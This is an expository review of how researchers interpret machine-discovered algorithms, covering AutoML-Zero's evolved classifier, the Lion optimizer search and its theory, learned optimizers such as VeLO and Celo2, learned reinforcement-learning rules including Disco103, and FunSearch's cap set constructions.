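| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.58 | 85.14 | 88.12 |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.44 | 78.44 | 80.78 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 97.90 | 98.21 | 98.60 |

The gains carried over to three image datasets that the search had not used. However, the baselines were simple, and the search space could not express convolutions, which good image classifiers of the time relied on.

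The evolved program combines four techniques. It makes two noisy copies of the input x by adding and subtracting a random vector u:

a = x + u, b = x − u

It computes its output from products of pairs of features, with a matrix W that holds one weight for each pair:

output = aᵀWb

The algorithm calculates the gradient g correctly and divides it by its length, so that only the gradient's direction affects the step. To make predictions on new data, it uses the sum of all the weight matrices it had during training. Researchers already knew a version of this technique that uses the average of the weights. The sum works equally well for choosing between two classes, because multiplying the output by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

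The program achieves this last effect by replacing the current weights with the sum at the end of Predict and restoring them at the start of Learn. During training the two functions alternate, so the replacement never affects a prediction. During validation Learn does not run, so the sum stays in place. The program therefore behaves differently in training and validation, even though nothing in its inputs marks the change. Here the difference is legitimate and useful, but a person reading the functions one at a time could easily miss it.

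### Cleaning and testing the code

Real and colleagues needed several methods to get from the raw code to this description. They first used an automatic analysis that traces the calculations leading to the prediction and deletes every instruction that cannot affect it. For example, it deleted a line that filled a vector with random numbers, because no later line used them.

Some of the remaining instructions affected the prediction without improving it. To find these, the researchers ran an ablation study on six pieces of code they had found interesting in the best program, removing each piece and then tuning the constants again. Removing the summed weights lowered accuracy by 4.11 percentage points, the products of pairs by 1.46, the normalized gradient by 1.20 and the input noise by 0.16. Removing the other two pieces made no significant difference, even though they had looked important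 to expert readers.

They also did the reverse and inserted each of the four useful pieces into simpler algorithms, where it helped too. A successful knock-in is good evidence that a piece of code works for general reasons and not only in combination with the code around it. The noise remains the weakest case because its effect is small and the researchers only suspect that it works as regularization, meaning that it keeps the program from fitting the training examples too closely.

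Reading the code also let the researchers predict one kind of failure. Instead of using a constant for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, some evolved programs calculated it from something else, such as the length of a vector that happened to have a suitable value on the small search tasks. On larger inputs, the vector's length changes, which changes the learning rate and can sharply reduce accuracy. Tuning the program's constants could not fix this, so the researchers had to find the line by hand and replace it with a constant, which restored performance.

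People could therefore read all of the best program, explain most of it, and foresee some of its failures. The explanation appeared in the same paper as the program. Researchers could explain it that quickly because they recognized nearly everything that evolution had found.

### Changing the task to see what evolves

Knock-outs show what a piece of code contributes, but not why the search produced it. To study why, Real and colleagues started evolution from the small neural network it had rediscovered, changed one condition of the task, and ran the search 30 times. They compared the results with 30 control runs without that condition.

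| Condition | Control | Technique that evolved | Runs with condition | Control runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples | 800 training examples | Noise inside the network | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 10 passes over the data | 100 passes | Shrinking learning rate | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| 10 classes of object | 2 classes | Learning rate computed from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

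A network that sees only 80 examples can easily memorize them. The evolved noise makes this harder, much like dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. A shrinking learning rate helps when training is short, because large early steps make fast progress and smaller later steps let the network settle close to a good solution.

The code for the shrinking rate looks nothing like what a person would write. In one program, the learning rate starts at 0.37, and after each example the program replaces it with its own arctangent. The arctangent of a positive number is always smaller than the number, so the rate falls to 0.354, then 0.341, and so on. The line is easy to read, but its purpose is clear only to someone who has worked out that the variable is the learning rate.

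In the third result, evolution set the learning rate from the average of the weights in 24 of 30 runs, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident. The researchers could read the code and predict when this pattern would appear, but here they write that they do not know the reason for it.

The controls make this stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of a single winning program, because they show that the task condition caused the technique to appear more often. But they support predictions about many runs better than predictions about one, since noise evolved in only about a quarter of the runs where it would have been useful.

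### The search that found Lion

Three of the four researchers behind AutoML-Zero later worked on the search that produced Lion. In the later search, Chen and colleagues used standard software for the network and its gradients and searched only for the update rule. They started from AdamW instead of an empty program. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, which gives each weight its own step size, and applies weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero.

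Each candidate in this search is a function that takes the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two variables for storing information between steps. It can contain any number of statements, built from about 45 mathematical functions. In one proxy task, candidates trained a three-layer image network on a tenth of ImageNet, with the pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. In another, they trained a two-layer language model.

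Each search used 100 of Google's TPU V2 chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Only about a tenth of the programs had to be run, because the rest duplicated earlier ones. The team ran five searches and then another round that started from the best program found so far. In total, the searches took about 3,000 chip-days.

Changes to AdamW's formula, and not only better-tuned constants, must have contributed to the gain on the proxy tasks. When the researchers ran a search that could change only the constants, it did clearly worse than the full search, even with four times as much computation.

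Half of 50 runs began to overfit their proxy task early, but tests on larger tasks filtered out many of the overfitted programs. Lion came from a program that survived. The researchers chose it for its simplicity and low memory use as well as its results, so human taste played some part in the selection.

### From 21 statements to six

The raw program has 21 statements. Eight cannot affect the result, including one that subtracts a variable from itself. By the end of a search, about 70% of the statements in a typical program were redundant. Redundant statements are useful during the search, because each mutation changes only one statement and a larger improvement may need several already in place.

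Automatic analysis deleted the eight idle statements, and a small rearrangement left 12. People did the rest.

| In the 12-statement version | What people did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Squares m, takes the square root and divides m by the result | Replaced three statements with sign(m) | The result is the same |
| Stores the hyperbolic cosine of the update in m | Deleted it | The next step overwrites m before using it |
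| Limits the size of the gradient, then takes its arcsine | Deleted both statements | Tests showed no loss of quality |
| Multiplies the learning rate by about 0.0002 | Deleted it | Users choose the learning rate themselves |
| Updates the stored average in two stages, with constants 0.9 and 1.109 | Used a single constant, 0.99 | The result is similar |

Six statements remain. Most of the changes in the table are exact or supported by experiments, but the last one alters the algorithm more than it seems to. It combines two stages by multiplying their constants, 0.9 and 1.109, and Chen and colleagues round the product from about 0.998 to 0.99. The stored average covers roughly the last 100 gradients with a constant of 0.99, but would cover more than 500 with 0.998. The researchers tested Lion with the rounded constant, so the published results apply to the published algorithm. But Lion is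 an edited version of what evolution found, and its good results don't show whether the original constant was better or worse.

### One step of Lion

For each weight w, Lion stores one number m, a running average of past gradients. Given the current gradient g, it does the following:

c = β1 × m + (1 − β1) × g

new w = w − learning rate × (sign(c) + λ × w)

new m = β2 × m + (1 − β2) × g

The constant λ sets the strength of the weight decay. The defaults are β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99.

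Suppose the stored average m is 0.5 and the current gradient is −2. Then c = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.25. Its sign is +1, so Lion lowers the weight by one learning rate, apart from weight decay. The current gradient alone would raise the weight, but the positive average of past gradients outweighs it. The stored average then becomes 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.475. If the gradient stayed at −2, Lion would lower the weight for 12 steps, including this one, and raise it on the 13th.

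The example shows why Lion uses two constants. The smaller one, β1, gives the current gradient a weight of 10% when Lion chooses the direction. The larger one, β2, gives that gradient a weight of only 1% in the stored average, so the average retains older gradients for longer. In tests on ImageNet with a small image network, Lion needed both constants to beat AdamW. It reached 79.5% accuracy with both and about 78.2% with a single constant of 0.9 or 0.99, compared with 78.9% for AdamW.

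Lion uses only the sign of c, so it moves every weight by the same amount before weight decay. It also keeps no average of squared gradients, so it stores half as many optimizer values as AdamW. In one case, a training job that needed at least 16 chips with AdamW fit on 8 with Lion.

### Reported gains and admitted limits

Lion was originally tested on an unusually wide range of tasks. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of one image network, ViT-B/16, from 75.5% to 77.4%. On a much larger private collection of images, it matched AdamW's results with as little as a fifth of the computation. When used to train an image generator, it reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. Two optimizers from an earlier automated search, PowerSign and AddSign, did worse than AdamW in the same comparison, so Lion was an advance for automated search. Google used Lion in a system that predicts clicks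 on search advertisements.

Chen and colleagues also reported where Lion's gains shrank or disappeared. On ResNets, an older type of image network, Lion was only slightly better than AdamW. Strong augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced the gain for ViT-B/16 from 2.0 points to 0.7. They expected no advantage with fewer than 64 examples per batch. AdamW worked best with batches of 256 images and Lion with batches of 4,096. Language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on a large and carefully filtered collection of text, predicted the text no better with Lion than with Adafactor, a relative of AdamW that needs less memory. The models trained with Lion did score slightly higher on tasks they performed after seeing one example.

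The researchers supported their idea that noise from the sign operation helps a network generalize with two measurements. On ImageNet, the network trained with Lion had a higher loss on the training images (0.75, compared with 0.61 for AdamW) but did better on new images. When they randomly disturbed the trained weights, Lion's training loss rose to 1.37 and AdamW's to 3.74, so Lion had settled in a flatter region. Both results fit the explanation, but they come from one network and don't isolate noise as the cause, so the explanation remained tentative.

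### What problem Lion solves

Nobody had proved that Lion's formula would reliably reach a minimum, or worked out what its weight decay was doing. The first theory arrived in October 2023, eight months after Lion, from a different group at the University of Texas at Austin. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, showed that Lion looks for the lowest loss among solutions in which no weight is larger than 1/λ in absolute size:

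minimize loss(w), subject to |w_i| ≤ 1/λ for every weight w_i

The bound exists because the sign term's magnitude never exceeds 1. Suppose λ is 0.1, so the bound is 10, and a weight starts at 12. The decay term λ × w is 1.2, which is more than the sign term can cancel, so the weight shrinks whatever the gradients are. At 10, the two terms can balance. Weights that start outside the bound approach it exponentially fast, and weights inside it stay inside.

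It is harder to show that Lion also lowers the loss once the weights are inside the bound. The loss can rise for a while, because the stored average may carry a weight past its best value. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can only fall as the process runs. In the notation used above, it is

H = loss(w) + k × sum over i of (|m_i| + λ × w_i × m_i)

where k is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on Lion's settings. Inside the bound, λ × w_i lies between −1 and 1, so no term in the sum can be negative. H therefore equals the loss plus a penalty for momentum that has not yet played out. The penalty vanishes when m is zero, so the lowest possible value of H is also the lowest possible loss within the bound. Chen, Liu and colleagues prove that H never rises in a version of Lion with infinitely small steps, and they analyze ordinary steps separately. They found the function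 by starting from two known inequalities and working backward "with some guesswork".

The researchers tested two of the theory's predictions. They trained a small image network with λ = 10, which implies a bound of 0.1, and all its weights were within the bound after about 200 steps. Without weight decay, the weights kept growing. The theory also predicts that weight decay will not raise the final loss until the bound excludes the best solution. If the best value of a weight is 1.5, for instance, this happens when λ exceeds 1/1.5, or about 0.67. In the experiments, the final loss started to rise only once λ passed a threshold.

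This explanation is much firmer than the one about noise. It establishes what Lion minimizes and what its weight decay does, but not why Lion should beat AdamW on some image networks or why its advantage depends on the batch size.

The theory began as an attempt to understand Lion, an evolved program, but it also helped explain Muon, an optimizer that people designed by hand. It covers a family of optimizers that replace Lion's sign function with other functions and so impose other limits on the weights. In 2025, *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* placed Muon in this family. Muon with weight decay limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

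### Lion in the comparisons of 2025 and 2026

Independent tests have mostly found that Lion performs about as well as AdamW on language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 optimizers, tuning each one separately. To reach the same loss, Lion needed at most 5% more training data than AdamW, and sometimes less, but it did worse relative to AdamW as the models grew. The largest model tested with Lion had 520 million parameters.

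Chen and colleagues had reported the opposite trend. In their tests on a collection of books, Lion reached AdamW's results 1.5 times as fast with a medium-sized model and twice as fast with a large one of 731 million parameters. Differences in tuning may explain part of the conflict. Wen and colleagues found that correcting the learning rate in a widely copied training recipe could double AdamW's speed on a small model, a gain as large as many of those claimed for new optimizers. They also found that Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so a test that gives both the same value is unfair to one of them.

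The type of data may also matter. Wen and colleagues trained on less than one full pass over a very large collection of text, and found that training and validation losses followed roughly the same trend for every optimizer. If Lion's advantage is that it helps models generalize, it would help little in that setting. This would also fit its smaller gains under strong image augmentation, which also helps models generalize. So the noise explanation may still be right, but these comparisons did not test it directly.

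Smaller comparisons gave similar results. Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, tested AdamW, Lion and Sophia, a hand-designed optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss. All three performed roughly similarly. Lion used the fewest GPU hours, Sophia reached the lowest loss, and AdamW produced the models that did best on later tasks. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that Lion benefits from larger batches, as its inventors had reported. The best optimizer in that comparison was AdEMAMix, also designed by hand.

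From their own tests, Lion's inventors correctly identified two of its main limits, the small gains on large text collections and the need for large batches. They did not foresee that it would fall behind as language models grew. This became clear only after two and a half years, when others ran carefully tuned comparisons, even though people had already read its six lines of code and proved a theorem about them.

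*Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026) still describes AdamW as the reference optimizer for most language-model training. Its strongest challengers, Muon and SOAP, treat the weights of a layer as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. Wen and colleagues found that these methods were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on small models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters, and they projected that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion. More recently, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reported that both methods consistently beat AdamW when training models with several billion parameters on trillions of tokens.

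The search that found Lion could not have found either optimizer, because its list of functions did not include matrix multiplication, which both depend on. Chen and colleagues had acknowledged in 2023 that the list lacked functions needed for advanced second-order methods, and that the search space favored algorithms similar to those popular at the time.

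## Can people explain learning rules stored in a neural network's weights?

People can explain these rules when the network is small or has few inputs. Researchers have found familiar techniques inside small learned optimizers and have replaced one learned rule for reinforcement learning with a formula. The largest learned rules, VeLO and Disco103, are much harder to explain. People can describe how they behave in particular tests but know little about how the weights produce that behavior.

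### How an outer loop trains a rule

A learned optimizer is an update rule that is itself a neural network. Training one takes two loops. The inner loop uses the rule to train an ordinary model for a number of steps, and the outer loop adjusts the rule's weights so that the next inner loop trains its model better.

Suppose a rule subtracts c × g from a single weight w, as in the example in the first section, and the outer loop can adjust c. Starting from w = 1, two steps on the loss w² bring w to (1 − 2c)² and the loss to (1 − 2c)⁴. When c is 0.1, the loss is 0.41 and its slope with respect to c is about −4.1, so a slightly larger c would lower the loss. The outer loop might raise c to 0.11, which reduces the loss to 0.37, and then repeat the process. A learned optimizer has a network of adjustable numbers instead of one, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of them.

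Calculating the slope through a long inner loop takes a lot of memory and often gives unstable results. Many researchers use evolution strategies instead. These methods make small random changes to the rule's weights, run the inner loop with each version, and shift the weights toward the changes that worked best.

### Familiar techniques inside four small optimizers

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks: linear regression, minimizing a standard test function with a curved valley, a toy classification problem, and recognizing handwritten digits (MNIST). On each task, the learned optimizer had a lower average loss over the run than three hand-designed optimizers, even though the researchers had tried 2,500 settings for each hand-designed one.

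The optimizers were recurrent networks, which keep a list of numbers h, called the state, from one step to the next. For each weight w of the model in training, the optimizer receives only the gradient g and calculates

new h = F(h, g)

new w = w + r · (new h)

Here F is the recurrent network, and r is a list of learned numbers that converts the state into a change in w. Momentum, a standard technique that accumulates past gradients, has the same form, but its state is a single number and F is β × h + g.

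The researchers examined the networks in two ways. First, they froze the state, fed in a range of gradients and plotted the resulting change in w. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope depends on the learning rate. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens the ends of the line.

Second, they looked for fixed points, which are states that stop changing if the gradient stays constant. Close to a fixed point, a complicated network behaves almost like a linear one, and its equations separate into independent parts:

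new v_j = β_j × v_j + α_j × g + constant

Each part is ordinary momentum with its own memory length, set by β_j, and its own learning rate, α_j. For most of the optimizers, one or two parts accounted for nearly all of the optimizer's behavior.

Early in its training, one optimizer for linear regression performed exactly as well as momentum. The researchers extracted its most important part, a single equation, and found that β and α matched the best momentum settings for that task. By itself, this equation reproduced the whole network's behavior almost exactly. With more training, the network beat momentum.

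All four optimizers had also learned a soft form of clipping, although the one for linear regression hardly used it. Two had learned a schedule that first raises the learning rate and then lowers it. They can do this without a clock as an input because the state drifts toward its fixed point even when the gradient is zero, and the learning rate changes as it does.

The optimizers also lowered the learning rate after a series of large gradients. Adam, a standard optimizer and the basis of AdamW, has a similar effect, but these optimizers used a new mechanism. In three of the four, large gradients pulled the state toward different fixed points, where the same gradient caused a smaller change in w.

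The optimizer for handwritten digits was the hardest to explain. Above a certain size, larger gradients led to smaller changes in w. This pattern appeared in several training runs with different random seeds, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues could not say what it was for. The optimizer also used different learning rates for different layers. It may have recognized the layers by the size of their gradients, but the evidence for this is only correlational. The researchers say they lack a complete picture of how the mechanisms work together.

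These systems were very small. Each inner loop had 200 steps, the largest model used in training had 82,250 weights, and training an optimizer took a few hours on one TPU core.

### VeLO and its 4,000 TPU-months

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained VeLO, a single optimizer meant to work on any task without tuning. Training it took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips and used around 4,000 TPU-months of computing. VeLO trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks, which were fairly small, and more than four times as fast on about half of them.

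VeLO is also much more complicated than the networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues analyzed. For each block of weights in the model being trained, a recurrent network with 512 units generates the weights of a tiny second network, which calculates the updates. The inputs include the current loss and the fraction of training completed. No single curve of update against gradient can describe this rule, because the curve changes with the other inputs.

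Metz and colleagues therefore studied VeLO by observing its behavior, and wrote that learned optimizers are often even more inscrutable than hand-designed ones. They found that its steps first grow and then shrink over a training run, although nobody had programmed a schedule. Step sizes for different blocks of the same model could differ by a factor of a million. The loss dropped sharply just before the end of training, whatever length they specified.

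The outer loop scored VeLO only on the final training loss, so progress earlier in the run had no value in itself, which helps explain the last result. The same goal makes it less surprising that the loss tended to rise slowly when people kept training past the planned end without adjusting VeLO's state. But these explanations rely on how VeLO was scored and would fit any rule trained toward the same goal. Metz and colleagues listed reverse engineering VeLO's techniques as an open question.

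Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four larger tasks from an industry benchmark. VeLO reached the target for training loss or accuracy within the time limit on only one task, while Adam with default settings reached it on all four. They also found that VeLO does need tuning, because users must specify the number of training steps in advance. Specifying 75% of the real number made VeLO succeed on one task where it had failed, and fail on another where it had succeeded.

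VeLO did better on data that the models had not trained on, reaching three of the four validation targets in time, while Adam reached one. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO may have fitted the training data less closely, which helps on tasks where models overfit. This benefits users, but VeLO was not trained for it. Rezk and colleagues conclude that the results call the value of the 4,000 TPU-months into question.

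### Learned optimizers in 2025 and 2026

Later tests suggest that VeLO works well on models of moderate size. *PyLO* (2025) found it competitive with Adam on image networks and on GPT-2, a small language model. But *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that VeLO fails on models with more than 600 million parameters.

Moudgil and colleagues trained their own optimizer, Celo2, for 4.5 GPU-hours on images of 8 by 8 pixels. It remained stable when used to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than those in its training, and was competitive with tuned AdamW. This is partly because the network controls less of the update. Celo2 rescales each update to a standard size and then multiplies it by a learning rate that the user chooses, so people know how large the update will be whatever the network outputs, even if they can't explain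 its direction. Celo2 also uses a technique from Muon, the hand-designed optimizer, that evens out the update across the directions of a weight matrix.

In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) rely on human designs during training as well. Their outer loop first trains the network to imitate Muon or AdamW, then gradually shifts to rewarding low loss. The resulting version of Celo2 beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was still best at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues write that hand-designed optimizers still dominate in practice.

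### A learned substitute for value functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Most hand-designed algorithms also train a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. They usually improve this estimate by bootstrapping, which uses the estimate for the next situation to correct the estimate for the current one.

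*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) tested whether an outer loop could discover something similar by itself. In its method, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), each agent outputs 30 extra numbers that have no preset meaning. A recurrent network takes the agent's recent rewards and outputs as input and produces targets for both the policy and the 30 numbers. The extra numbers can improve the agent's behavior only if the network learns to use them.

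The outer loop trained LPG on small grid worlds and other toy problems. The researchers then fixed an agent's policy in a grid world and tracked the 30 numbers. Some became large near rewards, and these large numbers spread to neighboring squares, much as true values do. When the researchers started from two different random sets of numbers, both converged to the same result. A version of LPG that had an ordinary value function and only had to learn how to update the policy performed much worse, so the learned predictions were important for LPG's success.

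LPG beat a standard hand-designed algorithm on most of the toy problems and learned to play several Atari games. The analysis gives a better explanation of what the 30 numbers represent than of how the network calculates their targets.

### A network replaced by a formula

Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, made their rule easier to understand by learning only one part of it. They started from PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy. For each action, PPO uses two numbers. The ratio r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the advantage A measures how much better the action is than the policy's average. PPO maximizes the average of r × A − drift, where

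drift = max(0, (r − clip(r)) × A)

and clip(r) limits r to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, A is 1 and r is 1.5, the drift is 0.3 and the result is 1.2. A ratio of 1.2 gives the same result with no drift, so PPO gains nothing by raising the action's probability further.

Lu and colleagues replaced the drift formula with a neural network and called the result Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO). An existing theorem guarantees that an algorithm of this type improves the policy with every update and reaches the best possible return if the drift is never negative and is zero and flat at r = 1. The researchers built these conditions into the network, so the theorem applied to LPO before anyone understood what it had learned. However, real agents follow the theory only approximately.

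They also limited the network's inputs to r and A, partly because more inputs would have made it harder to analyze. A function of two numbers fits on a single heat map, so they could see the whole function and compare it with PPO. A version trained from scratch learned something like PPO's clipping. The main version started close to PPO and moved away from it, which suggests that PPO's formula was not the best one available. One new feature, which the researchers call rollback, is optimism about actions that earned low rewards in the past.

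The researchers then used the features they had found to write a formula called Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). In simulated robot tasks, LPO and DPO both did better than PPO, including in environments not used to train LPO. As with the two rules that Wan and colleagues drew from architecture search, people understood what had been learned well enough to build something that worked without the learned network.

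### What people know about Disco103

DiscoRL returns to LPG's broader approach on a much larger scale. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a summary of their *Nature* article, describes a network that sets the learning targets for a large population of agents, each in its own environment. The agents again make predictions with no preset meaning. Training on 57 Atari games produced the rule Disco57. Adding two more collections of environments, for a total of 103, produced Disco103, which took 60 hours to train on 2,048 TPU cores.

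The team reports that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. The rules worked in environments they had not been trained on, and for agents with more parameters than those used in training. Performance improved as the number and variety of training environments increased.

An analysis by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues found that the predictions identify important events in the near future, such as large rewards and changes in how random the agent's choices will be. This partly explains what the rule tracks, but it is far from a formula for the rule and gives little idea of where the rule will fail.

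Two studies from November 2026 looked for failures by testing Disco103 in new settings. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used it to train small agents on six tasks. Four of the tasks were Atari games, in which the agents received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of images and had much less time to learn than in DiscoRL's own tests. The table shows each method's average scores across five agents. DQN is a standard algorithm from 2015, and the random rule has the same kind of network as Disco103 but untrained weights.

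| Task | Random rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 did better than DQN on two tasks and worse on four. In Breakout, it was hardly better than the random rule, even though Breakout was one of the 57 Atari games used to train it. However, the agent and the form of its input differed from those used in training. Gaspard notes that a good rule can also do badly if the agent is too small or its learning rate is unsuitable, so the scores alone don't identify the cause of the poor results.

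*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 alongside other agents that were learning at the same time. In a short navigation task, the team's score rose by 1.07. But when the researchers paired the trained Disco103 agent with the original, untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than at the start. By this measure, the Disco103 agent had become slightly worse, and its partner's learning had hidden the decline.

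Disco103 did better in a cooking game. Its agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners, while agents trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Luo and Li also found that the predictions had become almost uniform, with nearly equal weight on every outcome. This seemed to help by keeping the agents' choices varied. In this setting, the predictions apparently had a different function from the one DiscoRL's developers had described.

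### Does legibility cost performance?

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared learning rules stored as networks with rules written as formulas or code, which are easier to read. They got formulas by searching for an equation that reproduced the network's outputs. They got code by giving a language model, o3-mini, a hand-designed algorithm and having it propose improvements. The comparison included LPO, LPG and two learned optimizers for reinforcement learning. One optimizer was simple, and the other, OPEN, also receives information such as how far training has progressed and which parts of the agent's network have become inactive. They kept LPG as a network because neither a formula nor code was practical for it.

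| Learned rule | Inputs | Formula, compared with network | Code, compared with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | 7, all calculated from r and A | About equal | Worse on training tasks, better on new ones |
| Simple optimizer | 8 | Did poorly | Better on both |
| OPEN without memory | About 20 | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | 20 | Not tried | Better on new tasks |
| LPG | 19 | Not tried | Not tried |

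Turning the LPO network into a formula lost almost no performance. For a rule with about 20 inputs, the search for a formula got stuck on nearly constant equations, and the language model could not make good use of the extra inputs. Rules with memory are even harder to turn into formulas, because the formula has to take earlier inputs into account. For LPG, including 20 steps of history would require 380 variables. The language model could not attempt LPG either, because there was no suitable hand-designed algorithm to start from.

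Although the results for code were good, the successful programs stayed close to the algorithms the language model started from. The one that beat OPEN on new tasks was very similar to Adam. The optimizers written as code also used learning rates that people had tuned for each environment. Goldie and colleagues trained each rule only once, and they expect their advice to change as language models improve.

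A rule can also be readable but hard to explain. Goldie and colleagues rated the formulas only "medium" for interpretability because their many constants obscured what the formulas did. They rated the code "good", partly because the language model explained each proposal in plain words. Those explanations are a useful starting point, but they are not tests like those Real and colleagues ran on AutoML-Zero's code.

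How much performance is lost by making a learning rule legible depends largely on which inputs people give it. Lu and colleagues used few inputs and found a formula that beat PPO. OPEN adds inputs to help an optimizer cope with problems specific to reinforcement learning, and in the comparison only a neural network could use all of them well.

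## What do people learn from programs that language models write in a search?

People learn most from these searches when the winning program is short and an expert studies it. In the clearest case, researchers noticed a symmetry in a few lines of code, searched only for solutions with that symmetry, and found better ones. People often learn little from the program itself and learn instead from the mathematical object it constructs. By late 2026, language models were also producing important algorithms with proofs, and people had to extract the ideas from the proofs.

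### How FunSearch works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a program search for problems where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. People write the evaluator and a skeleton, which is a complete program except for one function. The search rewrites only that function, in rounds:

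1. The system picks two stored versions of the function, favoring versions that score well and are short.
2. It puts both into a prompt, the worse one first, and adds the opening line of a third version.
3. A language model writes the rest of the third version.
4. The evaluator runs the whole program and scores the result. The system discards programs that take too long, use too much memory or return an invalid answer.
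5. The system stores the remaining programs, which can then appear in later prompts.

FunSearch keeps the language model's weights fixed, so all the progress accumulates in the programs it stores. It divides these programs into separate populations to keep them varied. Every four hours, it deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts each deleted population from a top program in a surviving one. The team chose a fast model over a better but slower one, and used about a million samples for its results.

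People could read the rule that FunSearch found for bin packing, one of its test problems, and explain why it worked. In bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time and have to fit into as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch's programs did this only when the item would fill the bin almost completely. Otherwise they usually chose a bin with more space, which avoids leaving small gaps that no later item is likely to fill. On simulated sequences of 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit.

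### The symmetry in the cap set search

A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three vectors add up to zero. The sums wrap around, so 3 counts as 0. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would break the rule, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which wraps around to (0,0). Mathematicians want to find the largest cap set, but know its exact size only up to six dimensions.

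The skeleton for this problem starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority vector that does not break the rule. FunSearch evolved the function that assigns the priorities. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 vectors, larger than any known before, but only in 4 of 140 runs. The evolved function checked whether a vector had the same entry in mirrored positions, such as the first and the last. From this clue, the researchers worked out an explicit description of the set by hand and found that it shared some properties with a famous cap set in six dimensions.

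They learned more from a related problem about very high dimensions. To compare cap sets across dimensions, mathematicians take the n-th root of the size of a set in n dimensions. For the new set this is 512^(1/8), or about 2.18. The cap set capacity is the highest value this number can approach. Nobody knows its exact value, but any good construction gives a lower bound.

The best constructions use admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. Like cap sets, admissible sets consist of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2. All the vectors in an admissible set have the same number of nonzero entries, but no two have them in the same positions. Any three vectors must have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 0 and 1, or 0, 0 and 2, in some order. FunSearch found an admissible set of vectors with 12 entries, 7 of them nonzero. The set is complete,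 meaning that it contains one vector for each of the 792 ways to choose the positions of the 7 nonzero entries.

When the researchers read this program, they saw that it treated positions with the same remainder after division by 4 as a group. With positions numbered from 0, the groups are {0, 4, 8}, {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10} and {3, 7, 11}. They then checked the set itself and found that it was symmetric, in that rotating the entries within any one group of a vector gives another vector in the set. For example, if a vector in the set has 1, 2, 0 in positions 0, 4 and 8, the vector with 0, 1, 2 there and the same entries elsewhere is also in the set.

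This symmetry makes the search much smaller, because choosing one vector also chooses all its rotations, up to 3⁴ = 81 of them. The researchers restricted FunSearch to symmetric sets, which let it handle longer vectors.

| Construction | Lower bound on the capacity |
|---|---|
| Best known before FunSearch | 2.2180 |
| FunSearch, 12 entries | 2.2184 |
| FunSearch, symmetric sets only, 15 entries | 2.2195 |
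| FunSearch, symmetric sets only, 24 entries | 2.2202 |

About four fifths of the improvement came after people had read the code. The total improvement is still small compared with the gap to the best upper bound, 2.756.

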